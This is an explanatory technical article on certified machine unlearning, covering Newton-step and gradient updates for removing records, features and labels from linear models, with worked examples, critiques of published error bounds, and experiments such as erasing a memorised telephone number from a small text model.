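# Certified unlearning of features, labels, classes and concepts

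## What does certified unlearning promise?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. Certified unlearning adds a proof that the changed model is hard to distinguish from a model that the same training procedure would have produced on corrected data, meaning the original data with the unwanted part deleted or overwritten. That hypothetical model is called the retraining reference, and everything a certificate guarantees is relative to it.

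Data protection law created much of the demand for unlearning. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their personal data. Deleting it from the database may not be enough, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, mention a Google text-completion system that contained credit card numbers from personal emails. Retraining from scratch on corrected data would fix this, but it repeats the whole computation for every request and needs the original data, which the company may have no right to keep. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce almost the same model without full retraining, and a certificate quantifies how close the result is to the retrained model.

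### Training as minimisation

Suppose a company screens job applicants with a model it trained on its past decisions. Each row of the training set D is one past applicant. The columns are the features x, such as years of experience, test score and gender. The label y is the company's decision to interview the applicant, reject them, or refer them to another department. Training the simplest kind of model means finding a list of weights θ that turns an applicant's features into probabilities close to the recorded decisions.

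A loss function ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the weights fit one example z = (x, y). Training picks the weights that minimise the total loss plus a penalty on large weights:

L(θ; D) = Σ ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The penalty is the regularisation term, and λ sets its strength. The gradient of L is the vector of its slopes, one per weight, and it is zero at a minimum. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and it describes curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes when the weights move.

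A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the lowest one. It is strongly convex, with constant μ > 0, if it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (μ/2)t² in every direction. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, has a convex loss, and the penalty makes it strongly convex. The losses of deep neural networks are generally neither convex nor strongly convex, which is why the theory starts with linear models.

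The single minimum gives the proof a fixed target. A candidate model's gradient residual is the gradient of the training loss on the corrected data, computed at that model. For a strongly convex loss, it is zero only at the retrained model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, use a quantitative version of this fact, in which the candidate's distance from the retrained model is at most the length of the gradient residual divided by μ. A company can therefore bound this distance without computing the retrained model.

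### Indistinguishable from retraining

Training procedures usually involve chance, and certified methods add noise on purpose. Each procedure therefore gives a distribution over possible models, and the certificate concerns two such distributions. Write T for any set of models, for instance "all models that would reject applicant 4,017". Unlearning is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining if, for every such set,

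Pr[unlearning gives a model in T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retraining gives a model in T] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two procedures swapped.

At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so no probability under one procedure exceeds the corresponding probability under the other by more than about 10.5 per cent, plus δ. If retraining would give a model that rejects applicant 4,017 with probability 0.40, unlearning gives one with probability between roughly 0.36 and 0.44. At ε = 1 the range widens to about 0.15 to 0.78, a much weaker guarantee. The δ term allows for rare exceptions, so an outcome that retraining would never produce may still occur after unlearning, with probability at most δ. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning, where the two distributions are identical.

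Because the bound holds for every set of models, it also holds for anything computed from a model. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe this as preservation under post-processing in *The Unseen Threat*. If ε and δ are small, an outsider who queries the model, inspects its weights or runs an attack designed to detect deleted records cannot tell unlearning from retraining much better than by guessing.

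The definition comes from differential privacy, an older standard under which a training procedure must give nearly the same distribution of models on any two datasets that differ in one record. A model trained that way already meets the unlearning guarantee for any single deletion without an update, but the training requires a lot of noise. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that unlearning needs less noise because it has to hide only the removed data, not the data that remains. Their simplest example is the median of a set of salaries. If salaries can lie anywhere between zero and a million, differential privacy has to allow for unusual datasets in which one record moves the median by on the order of a million. But for a fixed set of retained salaries spaced a few hundred apart around the middle, putting one record back can move the median by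 at most a few hundred.

The certificate covers the new model by itself. Anyone who also saw the model before the deletion can compare the two, which can reveal information about the deleted data. Heinzler and colleagues note this risk for methods that release a second model.

### Removing a single record

The best-known construction comes from *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo et al., 2020) and applies to linear models with convex losses. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes the construction's steps, the first of which happens before anyone requests a deletion.

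During training the company draws a random vector b, with one entry per weight, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then minimises L(θ; D) + b·θ instead of L(θ; D). The linear term tilts the bowl slightly in a random direction. This technique also comes from differential privacy. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) attributes it to Chaudhuri and Monteleoni, who proposed it in 2008.

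When a deletion request arrives, the company has trained weights θ₀ and wants the weights it would have found on the corrected data D′. It computes the gradient g of the loss on D′ at θ₀. This is cheap: the full gradient was zero at θ₀, so what remains after the deletion is just the deleted record's own contribution with its sign reversed. At the retrained model the gradient on D′ would be zero. If the gradient changed at a constant rate H, the Hessian on D′ at θ₀, then moving from θ₀ to θ would give the gradient g + H(θ − θ₀). Setting this to zero gives the update

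θ₁ = θ₀ − H⁻¹g

which is a Newton step, after the classical method for finding minima. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, derive it in this way. It is the standard example of an influence-based update, a closed-form change to the weights that estimates from gradients what retraining would have done.

As a toy example, suppose the model is a single number θ, the records are 2, 4 and 9, the loss on each record is half its squared difference from θ, and λ = 1. Without the random term, training gives θ₀ = 15/4 = 3.75. After the 9 is deleted, the gradient on the remaining two records at 3.75 is 5.25 and the Hessian is 3, so the Newton step subtracts 5.25/3 = 1.75 and gives 2. This matches the retrained answer exactly because the loss has constant curvature. The curvature of the logistic loss changes with the weights, so there the step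 misses the retrained answer slightly and leaves a gradient residual.

The random tilt b hides this residual. If r is the residual of the tilted loss, then the gradient of L at θ₁ on the corrected data, plus b, equals r. The gradient of L plus (b − r) therefore equals zero, which is the condition for θ₁ to be the exact minimum under the tilt b − r. So the unlearned model is the one that retraining would have given if the random draw had been b − r. In the toy case, a sloppy update that stopped at 2.1 would leave a residual of 0.3, and retraining with a tilt of −0.3 also gives exactly 2.1. If r is small compared with σ, the draws b and b − r are almost equally likely, and nobody who doesn't know b can tell whether the model came from unlearning or retraining. This requires b to stay secret, and even the best-informed attacker whom Marchant and colleagues consider, who sees the other users'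 training data and the model, does not see b.

How small r must be depends on σ and on the promised ε and δ. The company keeps a running upper bound on the length of the residual, adds to it with each deletion, and retrains from scratch once the total exceeds

σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ)))

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, this comes to about 0.023σ. The sloppy update in the toy case would trigger retraining at σ = 10, where the allowance is 0.23, but would pass at σ = 20, where it is 0.46. However, a tilt with σ = 20 typically shifts the originally trained answer by 20/4, or 5, on data whose values run from 2 to 9. With ten thousand records, the shift would be about 0.002. The scheme needs plenty of data per weight, or strong regularisation, for its noise to be tolerable.

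The company also has to choose σ before training, because the random term is part of the training loss, and at that point it doesn't know how many people will ask for deletion. If it trained without the term, no noise masks the residual, and this method cannot certify the model afterwards. If σ is too small, the company will have to retrain often, and if it is too large, the model will be worse from the start. The reference model is retrained with the same noise, so it gets worse too, and a close match between the two is no evidence that either is accurate.

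Other schemes add the noise at unlearning time. Zhang and colleagues first bound the distance between the updated and the retrained weights, then add normally distributed noise to the updated weights in proportion to that bound. The guarantee compares the result with a retrained model that also has noise added. This removes the need to plan ahead, but the bound must be tight to keep the noise small. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, their formula requires noise in every weight with a standard deviation about 43 times the distance bound.

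Marchant and colleagues report that the update of Guo and colleagues runs about a thousand times faster than retraining, or supports up to 10,000 deletions before retraining becomes necessary, with a small drop in accuracy. Marchant and colleagues also found that a malicious user can submit training data crafted so that deleting it later uses up the residual allowance and forces a full retraining. The certificate still holds, since retraining is always a valid way to honour a deletion request, but the speed advantage shrinks or disappears.

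The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed system stores rounded numbers and updates them again after each deletion. Zhao and colleagues show that a service can solve its stored equations perfectly and still produce a model farther from the retrained one than promised, because rounding errors have built up in those equations. They propose checking the finished model just before release, using rigorous bounds on the rounding error.

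### Five units of removal

The definition requires a corrected dataset D′ to retrain on. A dataset can be corrected in several ways, so the unwanted data don't have to be whole records. For the hiring model, the requests might look like this.

| Unit | Example request | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Record | An applicant withdraws consent | The same table without that applicant's row |
| Feature | The company wants gender out of the model | Neutral values in the gender column, or no gender column |
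| Label | An audit finds that one manager rejected people unfairly | The same applicants with corrected decisions |
| Class | The company abolishes the "refer" outcome | The table without any row labelled "refer" |
| Concept | The model should know nothing about career breaks for childcare | Unclear |

When a request names complete training examples, those examples are usually called the forget set. *POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning representations, defines the forget set for a class as every example with that label. For a feature such as gender, every applicant has an entry, so deleting the affected records would delete the whole training set. Warnecke and colleagues therefore state the guarantee for any corrected dataset, which covers feature replacement (changing the values in chosen cells), feature revocation (removing the whole column) and label unlearning (changing the labels but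 keeping the examples).

The scheme does not fit concepts. A concept here is a property, topic or behaviour that many examples share but that no single column or label contains. Career breaks for childcare, for example, may show up as a gap between two dates, a line in a cover letter, a switch to part-time work, or the wording of a reference. Any collection of such examples is usually only a sample of the complete concept set, meaning all the training examples that express the concept. Without the complete set, D′ is undefined, so there is no dataset for even a hypothetical retraining.

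### What the comparison leaves open

Even when D′ is clear, the guarantee only relates two training outcomes and does not directly limit what the model can do. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that unlearning in this sense removes only the additional knowledge the model gained from the forget set, so they prefer to call it untraining.

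A standard measure of memorisation quantifies that addition as the probability that a model gets an example right when the example was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. Suppose the hiring model reproduces the company's decision on a very typical applicant with probability 0.95, and would do so with probability 0.94 if retrained without her. Deleting her data can then lower that probability by about one percentage point. For an unusual case, such as a strong candidate whom the company rejected by a clerical error, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.10, so deletion could lower it by about 80 points. Both deletions could carry the same certificate. A model that had become unable to assess the typical applicant would fail certification, because retraining would not have produced such a model.

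The guarantee is also limited because it compares distributions of models, and two models drawn from nearly identical distributions can still disagree about particular inputs. Hsu and colleagues looked for such disagreements close to the forgotten examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, over 7 per cent of the forgotten images had slightly altered versions that the unlearned network still recognised more readily than a retrained one did. These tests used deep networks, for which certificates are hard to obtain. Hsu and colleagues also prove that such disagreement is unavoidable even for certified models, but the proof assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

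The larger problem remains even when the certified model perfectly matches a retrained one. If the company revokes the gender column, a model retrained without it might still favour men because the other columns reveal their gender. A correctly certified model would then favour men too. The certificate would be valid, but the company still wouldn't know whether its model had stopped using gender.

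## How are features and labels unlearned with a certificate?

Revoking the gender column changes many rows of the hiring data but deletes none. Warnecke and colleagues treat such a request as replacing each affected training example z = (x, y) with a corrected version z̃ = (x + δx, y + δy), where δx is the change to the features and δy the change to the label. The corrected data D′ are the original data D with the set Z of affected examples replaced by the set Z̃ of corrected versions. If Z̃ is empty, the replacement is an ordinary deletion of records.

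The method computes new weights from the loss gradients on the old and corrected examples. It then bounds the gradient residual and masks it by adding a random linear term to the training loss, as record removal does.

### The corrected examples

For feature replacement, the company overwrites the entry x[f] for feature f with a new value v:

Z̃ = {(x with x[f] = v, y) : (x, y) ∈ Z}

The value can differ from row to row. Warnecke and colleagues suggest, for example, overwriting a leaked credit card number with random digits.

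For label unlearning, the features stay and each affected example gets a corrected label y′:

Z̃ = {(x, y′) : (x, y) ∈ Z}

One swap can change both features and labels. This is necessary for language models because they learn to predict each word from the words before it. Each word is a label at its own position and a feature at later positions, so removing a memorised phrase means changing it in both roles.

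For revocation of a set of features F, the affected examples are the rows where at least one of these features is not already zero, and the correction sets them all to zero:

Z = {(x, y) ∈ D : x[f] ≠ 0 for some f ∈ F}

Z̃ = {(x with x[f] = 0 for every f ∈ F, y) : (x, y) ∈ Z}

If the hiring data use 0 for women and 1 for men, only the men's rows change. After updating the weights, the company deletes the revoked inputs from the model.

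Retraining without gender gives a model with one fewer weight, and adding numbers to the existing weights can't remove one. The column can be set to zero instead. The paper's Lemma 1 shows that this is equivalent to removing the column for models that process their inputs through weighted sums θ·x. A zero entry contributes nothing to such a sum, whatever its weight, so the loss for any choice of the remaining weights is the same whether the column is zero or missing. Both ways of training therefore lead to the same predictions.

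The data no longer affect the weight on the zeroed column. The penalty alone would push this weight to zero, but the random tilt b makes it settle at −b[f]/λ, which is almost never zero. Later applicants still have a gender, so if the company kept that input, the leftover weight would affect their predictions. Deleting the input does not weaken the certificate, because any processing of the finished model preserves indistinguishability.

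The lemma also covers neural networks whose first layer takes weighted sums of the inputs. It does not cover a model that first picks out an applicant's lowest test score, because a score set to zero would become the lowest.

### Two ways to update the weights

Warnecke and colleagues derive their updates by phasing the swap in gradually. They add a multiple t of the change in loss to the original loss:

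L(θ; D) + t · [Σ ℓ(z̃, θ) − Σ ℓ(z, θ)]

At t = 0 this is the original training loss. At t = 1 the old examples cancel out and it becomes L(θ; D′), the loss that retraining would minimise. Both updates use the gradient of the bracket at the trained weights θ₀:

g = Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ₀) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ₀)

As with record removal, this is also the old model's gradient residual before any update, and the company can compute it from the affected examples alone.

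The first-order update moves the weights against this gradient:

θ₁ = θ₀ − τg

For a short move Δ, the loss on the corrected data changes by about Δ·g, so it falls fastest when Δ points opposite to g. The gradient g doesn't determine how long the step should be, so the company has to tune the unlearning rate τ against a separate measure of success. For language models, Warnecke and colleagues use a score for how strongly the model has memorised a sequence. Unlike a step of ordinary training on the corrected examples, the update also subtracts the gradients of the old ones. It needs only a differentiable loss, and the computation per example grows in proportion to the number of weights.

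The second-order update replaces τ with curvature. For each t, let θ_t be the weights that minimise the partly swapped loss. The gradient at θ_t is zero for every t, so its rate of change with t is zero too. At t = 0 this gives

H_D · (dθ_t/dt) + g = 0

where H_D is the Hessian of the loss on the original data at θ₀. The minimum therefore starts to move at the rate −H_D⁻¹g. Following this rate all the way from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

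θ₁ = θ₀ − H_D⁻¹g

This update needs a twice-differentiable loss with an invertible Hessian. For a model with p weights and n training examples, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ time and p² memory. A company with a small model can compute the inverse once, store it, and answer each later request with a single multiplication. For larger models, Warnecke and colleagues estimate H_D⁻¹g from random batches without storing the matrix, and they note that this weakens the theoretical guarantee.

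The derivation also drops a term by using the curvature at t = 0 for the whole path. As t grows, the corrected examples gradually replace the old ones, so the curvature changes from H_D to H_D′, the Hessian on the corrected data. The Newton step from the record-removal method uses H_D′ from the start. The technical report of Warnecke and colleagues is inconsistent, using the original data to derive the update but the corrected data in the pseudo-code and the proof of the update's error bound.

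### A worked example

The difference matters even for two training examples, such as x = (1, 1) with label 2 and x = (1, 0) with label 1. The loss on each is ½(θ·x − y)² and the penalty is ½‖θ‖², so λ = 1. Training gives θ₀ = (0.8, 0.6).

Now the company revokes feature 2. Only the first example has a non-zero entry there, so its features change from (1, 1) to (1, 0). Retraining on the corrected data gives (1, 0).

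For the old version of the first example, the model predicts 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and the label is 2, so the error is −0.6 and the gradient is −0.6 × (1, 1) = (−0.6, −0.6). For the corrected version, the model predicts 0.8, so the error is −1.2 and the gradient is (−1.2, 0). Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives g = (−0.6, 0.6), whose length is about 0.85.

The original Hessian H_D has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). The off-diagonal 1s reflect the fact that both features are present in the first example. In the corrected data the features no longer occur together, and H_D′ has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The updates give these results:

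| Model | Weights | Length of residual | Distance from retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, no update | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| First-order, τ = 0.4 | (1.04, 0.36) | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| First-order, τ = 1 | (1.4, 0) | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Second-order with H_D | (1.16, 0.12) | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Newton step with H_D′ | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The published second-order update gets closer to the retrained weights but overshoots on the first weight because H_D still contains the overlap between the two features. With the corrected Hessian, the step reaches the retrained weights exactly, because the squared loss has constant curvature.

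In the table, the first-order update with τ = 0.4, the best value here, leaves a smaller residual than the second-order update with H_D, but with τ = 1 it leaves a larger residual than no update. The second-order result is still closer to the retrained weights than either first-order result. The certificate depends on the residual, and an error in the first weight adds three times as much to the residual as an equal error in the second, because the corrected loss is three times as curved in that direction.

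Deleting the second weight alone would give (0.8, 0), with a residual of 0.6. The first weight must also rise to 1 to account for outcomes that the second feature helped explain. *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (Wang and Wang, 2025) bases a method on these two steps for models whose features are spread across several organisations. The method subtracts the removed feature's contribution from the stored prediction scores, then fine-tunes the remaining weights. Wang and Wang prove a certificate for strongly convex losses.

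Changing a label avoids the Hessian problem. If the company corrects the first example's label from 2 to 0 instead, the update with H_D gives (0.4, −0.2), which is exactly the retrained model. The Hessian of the squared loss depends on the features but not the labels, so H_D and H_D′ are the same matrix. In binary logistic regression, the Hessian is also the same for either label, but the update only approximates retraining.

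### How much residual can remain?

The worked example was small enough to retrain. In practice the company needs a bound that it can calculate in advance, and Theorem 1 gives one for each update. The theorem applies to feature vectors of length at most 1. The vector (1, 1) is longer than that, so the worked example illustrates the updates but does not meet the theorem's conditions. The bounds use the following quantities:

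- k is the number of affected examples, which the paper writes as |Z|, and n is the number of all training examples.
- M is the size of the change. For each changed feature, take the largest change in any example, then add these up over the features.
- γ_z caps how fast one example's gradient at θ₀ changes as the example itself changes.
- γ caps how fast that gradient changes as the weights move, so it is a cap on the curvature that one example contributes.
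- γ″ caps how fast the curvature changes as the weights move.
- λ is the strength of the penalty, which guarantees the total loss at least that much curvature in every direction.

The theorem then bounds the residual by

(1 + τγn) · γ_z M k for the first-order update, and

(γ_z² γ″ / λ²) · M² k² for the second-order update.

Both start from the residual before any update. Correcting one example changes its gradient by at most γ_z M, so after k corrections the length of g is at most γ_z M k.

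M can be larger than the actual change. Suppose the company revokes 100 features, each with entries of up to 0.1. Then M = 10, but zeroing part of a vector whose length is at most 1 can't move it by more than 1. The proof depends only on the length of the change, so the company could use 1 in place of M. Warnecke and colleagues expect M to be small when there are many features, since each entry is then typically small.

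The theorem is stated for features, but the argument extends to labels. In binary logistic regression, flipping an example's label changes its gradient by exactly the vector x or its negative. This change has length at most 1, so g has length at most k when k labels are flipped.

The first-order bound is weak. The factor 1 + τγn is smallest at τ = 0, when the company doesn't update the model and relies entirely on noise, as in differential privacy. At τ = 1/(γn), roughly the rate that Warnecke and colleagues recommend, the bound is twice as large as with no update. So the theorem limits the damage the update can do, but it doesn't show that the update helps. The proof allows the step and the curvature to add to the gradient, which can't happen with a small step on a convex loss. If τ is at most 1/(γn + λ), the step shrinks every component of g, and the factor 1 + τγn can be replaced by 1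 − τλ.

The second-order bound is more useful because it depends on the square of ‖g‖. The step H⁻¹g has length at most ‖g‖/λ, and over that distance the curvature from one example changes by at most γ″‖g‖/λ. The Newton step would be exact if this change were zero. Its error is the change in curvature multiplied by the length of the step. Both factors are proportional to ‖g‖, which is why M and k appear squared. Small corrections are therefore very accurate, but twice as many affected examples can leave four times the residual, or sixteen times if each change is also twice as large.

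The first of two problems with the published second-order bound is the choice of Hessian. The bound is zero when γ″ is zero, as for the squared loss, yet the update with H_D leaves a residual of 0.49 in the worked example. The bound can therefore only hold for the update with H_D′. *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (2024), which bounds the residual of feature unlearning on graph data, takes the strong convexity it needs from the corrected data.

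The second problem is a missing factor. Every training example contributes to the curvature, so the change in curvature has to be summed over all n examples, including those that the request leaves alone. The proof writes this sum with k terms instead of n, and then loses that factor in its last line. Counting all the examples gives

n · (γ_z² γ″ / λ²) · M² k²

This agrees with the bound that *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) derives in the same way for deleting a batch of records. That bound keeps the sum over all remaining examples and also grows with the square of the number of records removed.

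To see what the missing factor does, take a logistic model with n = 10,000 applicants, λ = 1,000, γ″ = 0.25, γ_z = 1 and M = 0.1. For 100 affected rows, the published formula gives 0.000025 and the corrected one 0.25. The corrected bound for larger requests is as follows:

| Affected rows k | Bound with no update | Bound after a Newton step with H_D′ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25 |
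| 4,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Beyond 4,000 rows, the guarantee is worse after the update than if the model were left alone. These are worst-case figures, so the actual residual may still be much smaller. But the guarantee is weakest for columns such as gender or age, which can be non-zero in thousands of rows.

More data doesn't fix this. Suppose the company doubles the number of applicants and doubles λ to match. The bound halves for a single corrected row, but for a column with entries in every row, k also doubles and so does the bound. The company then needs twice as much noise. The larger dataset has twice the curvature, which offsets the added noise, so the weights shift by as much as before.

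Splitting the request into batches lowers the bound for the second-order update. If the company makes T updates, each correcting k/T examples, the bounds on the individual updates add up. Each is T² times smaller than the bound for one large update, so the total is T times smaller. For example, correcting 1,000 rows in ten batches lowers the bound from 25 to 2.5, but the company has to compute a new Hessian for every batch. Splitting doesn't lower the published bound for the first-order update, which is linear in k.

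For linear models, Guo and colleagues also calculate a tighter bound from the actual data matrix and step, instead of assuming the worst case for each. When they removed handwritten digits from a logistic model, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one, and the true residual was much smaller than either. Their derivation doesn't depend on how the corrected data differ from the original, so it also works for changed features if the company uses H_D′ and the corrected data matrix.

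### From a residual to a certificate

Even a tiny difference between the updated model and a retrained one can reveal what the company removed. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which each training example has its own feature. The weight on that feature is exactly zero if the example was never in the training data. An update that shrinks the weight to 0.001 brings the model very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight knows that the example was in the training data.

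The noise therefore has to mask the residual left by the update. Theorem 2, which Warnecke and colleagues take from Guo and colleagues, gives a sufficient condition. Let R be an upper bound on the length of the residual, and let p be the probability density of the random tilt b. If shifting b by a distance of at most R never changes p by more than a factor of e^ε, then the densities of the unlearned and the retrained model also differ by at most that factor.

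As with record removal, an update with residual r gives the same model as exact retraining with the effective tilt s = b − r. Under retraining there is no residual, and s has density p(s). Under unlearning, its density is an average of p(s + r) over the possible residuals r. Each of these values is at most e^ε · p(s), so the average is too, and the same argument gives the lower limit. Because the same s always produces the same model, these limits also apply to the distribution of models.

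Theorem 3 gives two noise distributions that meet this condition.

The company gets a certificate with δ = 0 if it draws b from a density proportional to exp(−(ε/R)‖b‖), because a shift of at most R changes ‖b‖ by at most R and so changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε. To sample b, the company draws a random direction and then a length, which averages dR/ε for a model with d weights.

Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = cR/ε in each weight gives an (ε, δ) certificate with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4. The typical length of this noise across d weights is √d · cR/ε, while the length of the other kind grows with d. At this δ, normal noise is therefore smaller for any model with more than about 19 weights. With 1,000 weights and ε = 0.1, the typical lengths are about 1,400R for normal noise and 10,000R for the other kind.

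The theorems require a strongly convex loss with second derivatives, so *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning methods, lists the method under certified unlearning for convex models. Warnecke and colleagues give logistic regression and support vector machines, both linear classifiers, as examples. The standard loss for support vector machines has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist, so the theorems would apply only to a smoothed version.

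The bound R also has to hold for every b. In the worked example, a residual of 0.49 would require σ of about 21.7 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, which is far larger than the weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Even this σ would be too small, because 0.49 is the residual without any tilt. Training with the tilt b = (10, 0) gives the weights (−3.2, 2.6), and the update with H_D then leaves a residual of 2.14. More noise makes the weights larger, which makes the residual larger, so no fixed R works for every b. With H_D′ the residual is zero for every b, so the company needs no noise.

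Theorem 1 has a milder form of the same difficulty. Its γ_z is evaluated at the trained weights, which depend on b. For logistic regression γ_z is at most 1 + ‖θ₀‖/4, so the company needs a limit on the size of the weights to calculate R. The averaging step in the proof of Theorem 2 makes the stronger assumption that the residual is independent of b, which is not strictly true of either update with logistic loss.

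Choosing σ in advance is harder for columns than for single records, because one request can change thousands of rows. In the logistic example with 10,000 applicants, σ = 11 covers a correction to 100 rows and shifts each weight by roughly 0.01 at most. Covering 1,000 rows in one step requires σ of about 1,100, which could shift each weight by about 1. If the company chose σ = 11 and a request for 1,000 rows arrives, it can stay within the bound by correcting ten rows at a time. That requires a hundred updates, each with a new Hessian, and retraining may well take less computation.

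## How well does certified feature unlearning work, and what does it cost?

Between 2021 and 2023, Warnecke and colleagues published tests on models that are small by today's standards. They tried the updates first on logistic regression, where the theorems apply, and then on neural networks, where the updates are not certified.

### The certified tests

The logistic regression tests used four datasets, with 80 per cent of each for training.

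| Data | Rows | Columns | What the request changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 33,716 | 4,902 | Removes columns for personal names |
| Android malware | 49,226 | 2,081 | Removes columns for web addresses |
| Census income | 48,842 | 81 | Sets marital status, sex and race to zero for randomly chosen people |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | Sets age, body mass index and sex to zero for randomly chosen people |

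The "number of features" in the results therefore counts whole columns for spam and malware, but single entries in some people's rows for the other two datasets. With 100 features to change, the first-order update, which computes gradients only for the affected rows, needed about 15,000 of them on the malware data and about 100 on the census data. None of the tests removed sex from every row of the census data, which would be the closest match to removing gender from the hiring model.

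For each number of features, Warnecke and colleagues drew 100 random combinations and averaged the results. On three of the four datasets, the second-order update left a gradient residual about ten times smaller than any other method. The residuals grew more and more slowly as the number of features increased, whereas the worst-case bound for this update grows with the square of the number of affected rows.

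They then fixed ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 and measured test accuracy with the noise these values require. If β is the bound on the residual, the noise in each weight needs a standard deviation of about 32β. Changing more features increases β and therefore the noise. With the second-order update, accuracy stayed close to that of retraining for up to about 60 changed features. Most other methods lost accuracy at 20 or fewer. The exception was sharding, which trains separate models on parts of the data, combines their predictions by majority vote, and retrains only the models whose data changed. It nearly matched retraining on the census and diabetes data but did worst on spam and malware.

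Accuracy fell moderately on the census and diabetes data as the number of features grew, but sharply on the spam and malware data. The noise caused these losses, not the missing features. When Warnecke and colleagues left out the noise, correcting 120 features lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, for both logistic regression and a small neural network.

### Do these runs carry the guarantee?

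The certificate holds only if β is an upper bound on the residual. Warnecke and colleagues estimated β from 100 sampled feature combinations instead of calculating it from their theorem, and they do not state whether they used the largest residual or an average.

Suppose β was the largest of the 100 residuals. If the next request is another random draw of the same kind, the chance that its residual exceeds all 100 earlier ones is at most 1 in 101. This is about the same size as δ, but it can't be treated as a slightly larger δ, because the definition has to hold for every request and real requests aren't random draws. For example, a common surname appears in far more emails than a rare one. If the residual for that surname is above β, the noise is too small for that request however often the company repeats the procedure. If β was an average instead, the residuals for many ordinary requests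 would exceed it too.

So the reported accuracies show how a plausible amount of noise affects these models, but the proven worst-case guarantee doesn't cover these runs. Using the proven bound would probably have ruined the spam and malware models. In the earlier example with 10,000 applicants, the corrected bound for 1,000 affected rows was 25, which at this budget requires a random tilt with a standard deviation of about 790.

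The company can fix this with fairly little computation. After each update, it can compute the full gradient on the corrected data, which takes one pass over the rows, and retrain if the gradient's length exceeds β. The residual then never exceeds β, whatever the request. A poor estimate of β would lead to more retraining but wouldn't break the bound.

### How much time does the update save?

These are the run times for changing 100 features:

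| Data | Retraining | Second-order update |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1.52 s | 5.42 s |
| Malware | 6.82 s | 0.63 s |
| Census | 2.94 s | 0.03 s |
| Diabetes | 0.0067 s | 0.0002 s |

The update was about eleven times faster than retraining on the malware data, but more than three times slower on the spam data. Warnecke and colleagues report a factor of 4 for malware, which doesn't match their own run times. About 90 per cent of the update's time on malware went into inverting the Hessian, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of columns. The spam data have more than twice as many columns as the malware data.

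Reusing a stored inverse saves this time, but the stored curvature becomes less accurate with every correction. The first-order update took 0.02 seconds on malware but left a much larger residual.

Splitting the request into ten smaller updates reduced the residual considerably, especially on the census and diabetes data, and improved accuracy slightly. It also takes ten times as long. On the malware data, ten updates would take about 6.3 seconds, almost as long as retraining. For models simple enough to certify, retraining is often so fast that unlearning saves little time.

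### A telephone number and some wrong labels

Retraining is much slower for neural networks, so an update could save more time. Warnecke and colleagues trained a model with 3.3 million parameters to predict the text of *Alice in Wonderland* one character at a time. They first inserted a sentence containing a telephone number into the book, repeating it until it affected between 200 and 2,000 training points. The trained model completed the sentence with the number.

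To unlearn the number, they replaced its digits with a phrase from the book, such as "under the mouse". They measured success by exposure. Rank all possible numbers of the same length by how likely the model is to produce them. The exposure of one number is

log₂(how many numbers there are) − log₂(its rank)

The most likely of 100,000 five-digit numbers has an exposure of 16.6, one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1, and the least likely has an exposure of 0. The average results were as follows:

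| Digits in the number | Before unlearning | After fine-tuning | After either update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 39 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 31 | 0 |
| 15 | 109 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 99 | 57 | 0 |

Fine-tuning, which here means one more pass of ordinary training over the corrected text, kept the model's accuracy high but often left the number extractable. The first-order and second-order updates both removed it. The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining. The second-order update was 28 times faster, even though it ran on an ordinary processor while the other methods used a graphics card. Accuracy began to fall as the number of affected points grew, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend the first-order update for fewer than 1,000 points.

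The exposures before unlearning can't be exact, because the definition allows at most 16.6 for five digits and about 50 for fifteen. They were probably extrapolated from a sample of possible numbers. The exposures after unlearning are oddly low. Both updates reached values below 0.001, which means the model ranks the number among the least likely 0.1 per cent. If the digits were random, a model that had never seen them could rank them anywhere, and their exposure would average about 1.4.

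Warnecke and colleagues tried three replacement phrases for each number and kept the one that gave the lowest exposure, which favours making the number as unlikely as possible under the model. This stops an attacker from extracting the number, but it doesn't make the model indistinguishable from a retrained one. Someone who already suspects a particular number might notice that the model assigns it an unusually low probability.

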